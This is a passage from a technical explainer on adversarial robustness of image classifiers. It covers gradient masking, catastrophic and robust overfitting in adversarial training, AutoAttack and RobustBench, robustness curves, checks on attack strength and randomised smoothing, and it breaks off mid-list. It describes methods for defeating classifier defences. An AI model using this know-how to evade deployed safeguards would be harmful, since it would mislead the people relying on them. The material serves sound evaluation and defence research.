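There is only weak evidence that masking is a practical obstacle, even though many attackers lack the time or skill to design a new attack. Square needs only the model's output scores, and it succeeded on most of the images that k-winners-take-all seemed to protect. An attacker with the logits can undo saturation with a single division. Previously published techniques defeated even "Ensemble everything everywhere", and once somebody has written an attack, others can reuse it with little effort. Masking may delay an attacker who knows only the standard tools, but a defender can't assume that every attacker is so limited.

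A model that shows evidence of masking may still have some robustness. The network of Atzmon and colleagues kept about 40% accuracy once its masking no longer interfered with the attack, and adversarial logit pairing seems to add a little robustness along with its misleading gradients. To measure how much of a model's apparent robustness is real, a tester has to use an attack that avoids the masking. If the tester attacks a copy of the model, a success counts only if the same altered input also fools the original.

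A failed attack can't show that a model has no adversarial inputs, whichever loss the attack uses. Showing that requires a proof, such as one based on a limit to how fast the margin can change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a digit classifier to support such proofs and verified that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32% when each pixel may change by up to 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial versions of at most 0.64% of the test images.

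## Can training against attacks lower the loss without adding robustness?

Yes. Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked versions of the training images, and that number can fall while the model stays as easy to attack as before, or becomes easier. Write A for this attack loss, and W(train) and W(test) for the worst-case losses on the training images and on new ones. Then

W(test) = A + [W(train) − A] + [W(test) − W(train)]

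Training lowers A, but either bracketed difference can grow and cancel the gain. W(train) − A grows if the model learns to defeat the training attack, so that the attack no longer finds damaging changes that still exist. W(test) − W(train) grows if the model learns to resist attacks on its training images in a way that doesn't carry over to new images.

### Robust to a single step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. Their training attack took one step, like FGSM, but moved the image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table gives their network's accuracy when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. The iterative attack repeats the same kind of step many times.

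| Training | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| On one-step attacks | 77.6% | 74.5% | 3.0% |

After adversarial training, the one-step attack did almost no damage, while the iterative attack worked nearly as well as before.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why. Call the image that one step produces x₁. The trainer minimises L(x₁, y), and a flexible enough network can bring this close to zero in two ways:

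- robust solution: L(x₁, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ≈ 0
- degenerate solution: L(x₁, y) ≈ 0, but max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) is large

In the degenerate solution, the loss surface curves so sharply near the image that a single gradient does not reliably indicate where the loss is high. Tramèr and colleagues call this solution a degenerate global minimum because its training loss is as low as possible.

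A made-up example with two classes and one pixel shows how training against FGSM can favour a less robust model. Suppose the attacker may raise or lower the pixel by up to 1. Model A has a margin of 4 on the original picture, and the margin falls steadily to 2.5 as the pixel rises. FGSM raises the pixel and finds a loss of 0.08 nats, which is the true worst case. Model B also has a margin of 4, which dips slightly when the pixel starts to rise and then climbs to 5. If the pixel goes down, the margin rises slightly and then drops to −2. FGSM follows the slope at the original picture, so it raises the pixel and finds a loss of 0.007 nats. Model B therefore has the lower training loss, although its loss on the worst permitted version of the picture is 2.13 nats.

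Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On 1,000 test images, the loss from the one-step attack was 19% of the loss from an iterative attack for an ordinary network of the same design, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the images, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradients led the one-step attack in the wrong direction. Saturation can't explain this, because those gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's.

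Attacks computed on other networks did more damage to the trained network than attacks computed on the trained network itself. With a limit of 16/256, a one-step attack computed on the trained network made it misclassify 26.6% of images, while one computed on Inception v4, an undefended network, made it misclassify 36.3%. Attacks computed on the trained network also fooled other networks less often. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the images they produced, compared with 39.2% of those produced using the ordinary network. Training had weakened the attack itself. Tramèr and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

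Ensemble adversarial training adds attacked images made on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training can't make those attacks weaker. The trained network strongly resisted attacks transferred from networks it had not trained with. But transferred attacks are a weaker test than white-box ones, and the supporting theory covers only attacks not much stronger than those made on the fixed networks.

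### Label leaking

A network trained on FGSM images can classify them more accurately than ordinary images. Kurakin and colleagues observed this on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change carries information about that label. In a two-class linear model with weights w, FGSM adds −ε · sign(w) to every example of the positive class and +ε · sign(w) to every example of the negative class. A network that learned to recognise this pattern could identify the class from the pattern alone, without using the rest of the image.

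"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made using the true label but misclassifies one made without it. In its experiments, the leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps, so the paper advises against measuring robustness with FGSM. A digit classifier from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

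*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect when attacks are built without the true labels, which the leaked pattern can't easily explain. It found that the gradients at an original image and its attacked version could point in slightly opposing directions, so a step meant to raise the loss lowered it. This closely resembles model B above and suggests that some apparent label leaking is the degenerate minimum.

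### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept trying to train with FGSM because PGD is slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that FGSM could work if each attack started from a random permitted change. They also found that small differences in the set-up could destroy all robustness, usually within a couple of passes through the training data (epochs). They called this catastrophic overfitting. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

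| Training attack | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

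The network with the highest ordinary accuracy had no robustness. Training took about 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with PGD, and the time saved was a good reason to accept some risk.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a similar run on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so someone watching only the FGSM results would have seen a sudden improvement. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD for most of the run.

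Their explanation is a loss of local linearity. If the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within the permitted range, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. They measured how close a network comes to this with

gradient alignment = E [ cos( ∇ₓ L(x, y), ∇ₓ L(x + η, y) ) ]

where η is a random permitted change. The value is 1 if the gradient keeps the same direction and near 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, at the same time as accuracy under PGD collapsed.

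The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, at a limit of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero brought gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71, so this filter caused most of the problem in this network. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

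Small signs may appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the training attack was already lowering the loss on a few images instead of raising it. Penalising these cases during training prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a particular response after a network has learned it from tampered training data. On this account, the network overfits to the FGSM change, which acts as the trigger. This is close to Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking.

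Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches, whereas earlier work mostly checked once per epoch. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then followed a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but for checkpoints after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared along the line.

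Pan concludes that training can't undo the drift because the drift barely changes the training loss. This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where FGSM accuracy doubled, which should come with a much lower FGSM loss. But whether the training loss stays flat or falls, it doesn't reveal the drift.

### Remedies for the collapse, and their limits

A random start helps less than it first seemed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it let FGSM training on CIFAR-10 work up to a limit of 9/255, rather than 6/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts work by exposing the network to more varied changes. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but forced every pixel to change by exactly the maximum amount, which removes that variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48%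 for normal PGD training.

What matters, they argue, is that random starts make the changes smaller. For a limit ε and step size α, the typical change per pixel (its root mean square) is

√( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this comes to about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, and the random start gave 45.60%. Smaller changes stay in a region where the loss is closer to linear, but the network then never trains on the largest changes an attacker may make.

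Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every limit they tried, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Adding noise to the training images is simpler. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that this also improves local linearity, while three other common image alterations (Cutout, Mixup and CutMix) do not. *SORA* (2026) describes another group of methods, which adapt the step size during training.

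With two steps of PGD instead of one, training still collapses, but only at larger perturbation limits. On ImageNet, at a limit of 6/255, FGSM training collapsed after three epochs with a random start but not without one, the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat these compute-heavy runs with other random seeds, so this may be chance.

Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images attacked with PGD drops too far. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's training method collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. The reset failed when Pan added it to plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights there. Pan is the study's only author and compared the method with other researchers' published results instead of retraining their models.

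### Masking in TRADES training

Training with several attack steps makes the degenerate minimum harder to reach, but still possible. One such method, TRADES, penalises differences between a model's outputs on original and attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used it to train networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. Some networks trained normally, but others masked their gradients.

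| Run | Ordinary images | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A trainer who picked the run with the higher accuracy under PGD would choose the unstable one, which is about half as robust as the other. The Square attack lowers that run's accuracy far more than PGD does, even though it uses no gradients, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

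The risk depends heavily on the training settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings and called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. With a penalty weight of 1, all the runs were unstable. With a weight of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable for batches of 128 images, seven for 256 and none for 512. With a weight of 6, two runs out of 50 were unstable. The problem is therefore mostly avoidable, but lowering the penalty weight to gain ordinary accuracy raises the risk.

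During one unstable run, accuracy was sometimes higher on attacked training images than on the original ones, much as in label leaking. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the training attack because both the attack and the penalty compare the network's outputs with each other, not with the correct label. Logit pairing also compares outputs with each other and has the same weakness. Some runs recovered without intervention, and Li and colleagues modeled a remedy on this recovery. It adds random noise to the images when a measure of the attack's convergence worsens.

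### Robust overfitting

Even if the training attack stays strong, robustness may not carry over to new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) kept training networks with PGD long after they had reached their best results. The loss on attacked training images kept falling, but the loss on attacked test images eventually rose. They called this robust overfitting. The table's error rates are the share of test images that the network got wrong under PGD.

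| Dataset and limit per pixel | Best checkpoint | End of training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint came shortly after the first cut to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Error on ordinary images then fell from 13.9% to 13.4% by the end of training, so the damage didn't show up in the clean results. The 22.8-point ImageNet figure needs more caution. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, the results varied a lot from epoch to epoch, and error on ordinary images also rose from 37.0% to 50.5%. Some of the 22.8 points therefore reflects a network that had become worse at classifying images in general.

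TRADES has the same problem. Its published error rate on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, depended on stopping training early. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped plain PGD training early too, using the same architecture and test attack, its error was 42.3%. Much of the apparent progress since PGD training had therefore come from early stopping.

Common methods for reducing overfitting didn't beat early stopping. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, stopping at the best result on 1,000 held-out images gave an error of 46.9%. At the end of training, the error was 48.8% with Cutout, which hides part of each training image, 49.1% with Mixup, which blends images, and 55.2% with the best penalty on large weights. Adding 500,000 images labeled by another classifier lowered the error to 40.2% at the best checkpoint, though results late in training varied widely.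 Larger networks were more robust, in line with the scaling laws for adversarial training, but they still got worse if training went on too long.

### Why does robust overfitting happen?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the evidence doesn't rule any of them out. Dong and colleagues point to label noise. An attacked image keeps the original's label, even though the attack may have changed what the image shows. Once the network has learned the general pattern, it can lower its training loss further only by memorising labels that no longer fit. This is plausible, because in a small human check by Bartoldson and colleagues, the original label seemed wrong for about 10% of their attacked images.

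Rice and colleagues also found less overfitting when the attacker was weaker, as expected if label noise contributes to it. On CIFAR-10, error rose by 2.7 points when changes were limited to a Euclidean length of 128/255 (about 0.5), compared with 8.2 points under the 8/255 rule, which allows lengths up to 1.74. But a weaker attack also makes the whole task easier, so this result doesn't show that label noise is the cause.

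*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) emphasises noise in the images. It tracked test images on which the network resisted attacks at the best checkpoint but not at the end of training. The network still classified the unaltered versions correctly, but their robust margin had shrunk. According to the paper, the network keeps the useful features it has learned but also memorises accidental details of the training images, which an attacker can exploit.

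Yu and colleagues removed different groups of images from training and found that the overfitting came from some of the images whose loss was small even under a strong attack. Raising the loss on these images reduced the overfitting. A low loss under attack therefore doesn't necessarily show progress.

The sharp-minimum explanation is that training ends at weights where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. New images give a slightly different loss surface, so the same weights may have a higher loss on them. Wu and colleagues therefore perturbed the weights as well as the images during training, which made the minimum flatter and narrowed the gap between training and test performance. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists smoothing among the published remedies, alongside methods that identify which attacked examples drive the overfitting.

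*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared the features a network used for each class at different stages of training. Some were cross-class features, which several classes share, as cars and trucks share wheels. The network relied on these shared features up to its most robust checkpoint, then increasingly dropped them for features specific to one class. After catastrophic overfitting, the shared features were almost gone. In both kinds of failure, robustness fell as the network used fewer shared features, but this doesn't show that dropping them caused the decline.

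These explanations can overlap. A network that memorises bad labels may well also end in a sharp minimum and lose shared features. A successful remedy doesn't show which explanation is correct, because most of the remedies also stop the network from fitting its training images so closely, which would help under any of them.

### Telling the failures apart

Rice and colleagues give a way to tell the two kinds of overfitting apart. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images. A trainer can therefore compare the losses under the training attack and a stronger attack, on both training and held-out images.

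| | Training images, weak attack | Training images, strong attack | New images, weak attack | New images, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness that carries over | low | nearly as low | slightly higher | slightly higher |
| Catastrophic overfitting | low | high | low | high |
| Robust overfitting | low | nearly as low | high | high |

In terms of the equation at the start, the difference between the first two columns estimates W(train) − A, and the difference between the strong-attack columns estimates W(test) − W(train). Timing also helps distinguish catastrophic overfitting, which usually happens within an epoch or two, from robust overfitting, which builds up over many.

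A training run can be vulnerable to both catastrophic overfitting and a slower decline in robustness. When Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for 200 epochs, the step size of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues had recommended led to catastrophic overfitting. Reducing it to 7/255 prevented this, but error under PGD still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training. GradAlign also prevented catastrophic overfitting, but robustness on test images still declined slightly with longer training.

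The comparison works only if the stronger attack is strong enough to expose the problem. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse with five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images. Pan found that three steps of size 2/255 weren't enough: accuracy under that attack rose to 86%, while ten steps of PGD fooled the network on most images. Even ten steps were too few for the unstable TRADES networks, and only an attack that doesn't use gradients exposed the problem.

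## How should robustness be measured?

The direct way to measure robustness is to attack the model as hard as possible and count the inputs on which it fails. That count depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, what the tester calls a failure, and how good the attack is, so the same model can get very different scores.

### Setting up the test

The tester fixes the threat model first, because a model that resists one kind of change can be weak against another. Croce and colleagues give an example with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of 1,000 foggy CIFAR-10 images correctly, but three networks with adversarial training against small pixel changes managed only 22.0% to 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of image damage, adversarial training does help.)

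Measuring robustness also requires a definition of failure. For a plain classifier, any wrong class counts as a failure. If a system can reject inputs, the definition must also say whether a rejection counts, and that choice can decide the result. Stutz and colleagues didn't count a rejected image as a failure when they tested their confidence-based defence. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked a network by Stutz, presumably the same defence, and allowed no rejections. The network classified 0.0% of images correctly at each of the usual perturbation limits.

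Studies also need to state the denominator of the attack success rate. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the tester divides by the 900, but 55% if the tester counts the 100 original mistakes as successes and divides by all 1,000. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all inputs, while many other studies attack only the inputs that the model first gets right.

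The second method is fine if the tester also reports ordinary accuracy. If an attack breaks 40% of the correct answers of a model with 95% accuracy, the model's robust accuracy is 57%. If it breaks 30% of the correct answers of a model with 80% accuracy, robust accuracy is 56%. The second model looks better by attack success rate, although it gives slightly fewer correct answers under attack.

A model that makes random choices may misclassify an unaltered image on one run and get it right on the next. When Zhang and colleagues tested "Ensemble everything everywhere", they therefore attacked every image, including any it had misclassified unaltered, and averaged the results over ten runs.

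Finally, the tester counts the model as failing on an image if any of the attacks succeeds, since a real attacker needs only one success. On one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks in AutoAttack separately left robust accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2%. Only 29.4% of images survived all four, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

### AutoAttack

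AutoAttack has fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Its four attacks search in different ways, and each makes up for a weakness in the others. The last column of the table comes from Croce and Hein's 2020 tests on deterministic models. For each attack, it shows the largest gap on any one model between robust accuracy under that attack and robust accuracy under the best of the four.

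| Attack | How it searches | Problem it guards against | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps of automatic size | a badly chosen step size | 89 points |
| APGD on targeted DLR | the same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | saturated outputs, or a loss that rises without changing the answer | under 12 points |
| FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, for nine classes in turn | a vanishing loss gradient, since it follows the logits instead | 59 points |
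| Square | up to 5,000 random trials, using only the model's output scores | gradients that give no guidance | 70 points |

APGD starts with steps twice as large as the permitted change so it can search widely. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of its recent steps raised the objective or if the best value has stopped improving. An ordinary PGD attack keeps the step size its user chose, even when the search is making no progress.

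Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. The remaining model's designers had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of theirs.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" calls AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, a minimal test for new defences, and it should be treated as one. When AutoAttack breaks a model, it produces altered inputs that anyone can check, but its failure shows only that those four attacks didn't find any. For example, the defence proposed in "Ensemble everything everywhere" held up well against AutoAttack but not against an attack designed for that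 defence.

AutoAttack's popularity is also a problem, because researchers who test every draft of a defence with it may keep whichever one happens to defeat it. Croce and colleagues worry about this, so they invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks on the models in RobustBench, the leaderboard they maintain.

### What the leaderboard shows

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has found, and also lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. On 2 April 2026, the leader for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The table compares it with two other entries.

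| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack behind the lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| The same network with MeanSparse added, 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a smooth stand-in for the added part |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus images made on another network |

MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. This makes the gradient a poor guide for finding adversarial inputs, so the stronger attack computes outputs with the real network but replaces MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would appear to make the network 1.6 points more robust, but under the stronger attack the network is 0.6 points less robust than without it.

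A reader who looks only at the AutoAttack column will pick the wrong leader, as Bunzel (2026) did in *VanillaBench* by naming the MeanSparse network the most robust on the basis of its 75.28%. The same mistake is possible on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists another MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the stronger attack, behind the leader's 42.66%.

Such large corrections are rare. For 94 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, the lowest known accuracy is within half a percentage point of the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is reliable for the kinds of model the entry rules admit, but a correction can only appear if somebody has looked for one. The leaderboard may also be behind the research, since its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024.

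Achieving high robust accuracy usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and most papers on defences don't show by how much. Bunzel compared the same CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found that the defended ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images. He had to use a similar design for about half of the models, but the gap was much the same, at 7.9 points, when he kept only exact matches.

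### Accuracy as a curve

A single limit such as 8/255 hides how close each surviving input came to failing. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail on each input. If d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change to input x, robust accuracy at any limit ε is

ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

where d(x) is 0 for inputs that the model already gets wrong. One set of attacks therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against the limit. The attack may miss an even smaller change, so the true curve can lie lower than the measured one but never higher.

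Two made-up models show why the curve matters. For the same ten pictures, in the same order, these are the smallest successful changes per pixel, in units of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12
- Model B: 0, 3, 5, 6, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22

| Limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 90% | 60% |
| 10/255 | 40% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 60% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 40% |

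Model A leads by 30 points at 8/255, trails by 20 at 10/255, and has no robustness left at 12/255. Training and tuning a model for one limit could easily produce a curve like A's.

Real models can also rank differently depending on how large a change the attacker may make. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one that Maini and colleagues trained against three kinds of change and one that Wang and colleagues trained only against changes limited at each pixel. When the attacker could make changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, the usual limit, Maini's network had 58.9% robust accuracy and Wang's had 70.3%. At larger limits, Maini's network had the higher robust accuracy.

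Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in that study, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the Euclidean limit changed. Crossings beyond the usual limit were rarer when the limit applied to each pixel. In that setting, Scionis and colleagues saw only one, between two ImageNet models.

The Defense Optimality Index ranks models without requiring a choice of limit. It is the area under a model's curve divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real one on every picture. The area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest successful changes, because a picture with a smallest change of 9 adds to the curve's height only from 0 to 9. The averages are 9.4 for made-up model A, 12.0 for made-up model B and 13.4 for the imaginary model, so A scores 70% and B scores 90%.

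B therefore ranks higher on the index, although A is far better against an attacker limited to 8/255. Averaging over every limit is a choice about which attackers matter, and it gives a lot of weight to changes that may be large enough to see. The index is a useful summary for someone with no particular attacker in mind, but anyone who has one should read the curve at that attacker's limits.

How a perturbation's size is measured matters as much as the limit on that size. The table gives results for the same two real networks under the study's strongest set of attacks.

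| Permitted change | Maini: robust accuracy | Wang: robust accuracy | Maini: index | Wang: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 8/255 | 36.0% | 67.8% | 45.6% | 83.7% |
| Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 58.9% | 70.3% | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| Sum of all changes up to 12 | 40.3% | 10.4% | 60.0% | 28.0% |

Wang's network is nearly twice as robust as the other network under the rule it was trained on. But its robust accuracy is only a quarter of the other network's under the rule in the last row, which lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

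### How hard the attacker tried

Robust accuracy also depends on how much computing the attacker uses, as Howe and colleagues showed for language models. Scionis and colleagues measure this in queries, where a query is either a forward pass through the model to get an answer or a backward pass to get a gradient. They built sets of minimum-norm attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

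On one ImageNet network, with image changes of Euclidean length up to 3, AutoAttack used about 2,200 queries per image and reduced accuracy to 20.3%. The new sets of attacks reduced it to 16.8%, 15.7% and 15.5%. The small drop from 15.7% to 15.5% suggests that these attacks can't lower accuracy much further, though a different kind of attack might.

When the change to each pixel was limited, the new sets of attacks did no better than AutoAttack, and on held-out models they did 0.2 points worse on average. All of their attacks follow gradients, so a model with gradient masking could appear more robust than it is. The new sets complement AutoAttack but can't replace its Square attack, which doesn't use gradients.

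More attack queries can only lower a model's measured robustness curve, so a tester can reject a weak model early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older model's curve after 12,000, running the remaining 8,000 queries on the new model can't reverse the result. A new attack could still reverse it by lowering the older model's curve.

### Checking the attack

An attack may find few failures because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Even a well-known attack can be weak in a particular implementation. AttackBench, a benchmark described by Cinà and colleagues, plots a model's accuracy under each attack against the size of the perturbation. It scores the attack by how close this curve comes to the lowest curve that all the tested attacks produce together. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute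 such differences to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

Some checks compare the attack with a rerun or with another attack.

| Check | Warning sign | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Use more steps and restarts | accuracy keeps falling | the first search stopped too early |
| Remove the limit on the change | success stays below 100% | the attack has a bug, or its gradients are useless |
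| Run an attack without gradients | it breaks inputs that the gradient attack missed | the model probably masks its gradients |
| Try altered inputs made on another model | they do more damage than the direct attack | the direct attack is missing nearby failures |

None of these checks proves that an attack is strong. If accuracy stays level as steps are added, the attack may have found every adversarial example there is to find, or it may be stuck, as PGD was on the saturated network of Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD attacks levels off after a few steps for most step sizes, so they consider the number of steps a misleading measure of strength.

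An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation can succeed every time on a model that masks its gradients, as PGD did on Feature Scattering. This success shows only that the gradients are useful over long distances. The defence may still mask them close to the original image, where a limited attack has to search.

The comparison with transferred inputs showed that the Stable Neural ODE was less robust than it had appeared. Images made on a related network lowered its accuracy by a further seven points, which put it 16th on the leaderboard instead of 5th. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates a similar comparison before the main evaluation. It compares attacks that have full access to the model with attacks that don't, using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between them.

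Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test that showed the original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was weak. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image has an adversarial input nearby. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the new layer has two arbitrary classes, and the tester sets its threshold so that random changes to an image don't easily produce one of these inputs.

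If the attack misses on the modified network, the attack is flawed, because a successful change certainly exists. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the attack works on the original network. The modified network keeps the parts of the earlier layers that make attacks difficult, but its planted inputs may be easier to find than the original network's adversarial inputs.

Pintor and colleagues (2022) proposed six indicators that a program can check automatically while an attack runs or after it ends. Two of them correspond to checks already described: the attack fails even without a limit, or its altered inputs fool a stand-in model but not the real one. The second result means that the stand-in leaves out something important about the defence. The other four concern the search itself:

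- **The gradient is zero or missing.** The tester should change the loss or put a smooth approximation in place of the part that blocks the gradient.
- **The output jumps after tiny random changes to the input.** The attack should average its gradient over many such changes.
- **The search passed through a successful input but returned a later one that fails.** The code should keep the best input it finds, as AttackBench does.
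- **The loss is still rising when the attack stops.** The attack needs more steps or a different step size.

These indicators save time because each one comes with a likely fix. But an attack can trigger none of the six and still miss failures, for instance by converging to a smooth local maximum of the loss that isn't the highest one.

### Proving robustness with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove, with a small statistical risk of error, that no change to the input within a set limit alters a system's answer, even for very large networks. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. In the version Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the noise on every colour value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

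Suppose the underlying classifier gives its top class to a noisy copy with a probability of at least p₁, and gives any other class with a probability of at most p₂. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. If the tester knows only p₁, the worst case is p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

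With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and 10% of them get a different answer. The attacker can succeed with the shortest move if all of those copies lie beyond a flat boundary, which must then be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the centre. Moving the image 0.32 towards the boundary puts the centre of the cloud on it, so half the copies get the other answer.

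The tester has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of copies. If the classifier labels all 1,000 copies "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies, all labeled "cat", takes a hundred times as much computation and increases the radius by about half, to 0.95.

The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- It covers the combined system, not the underlying classifier used alone.
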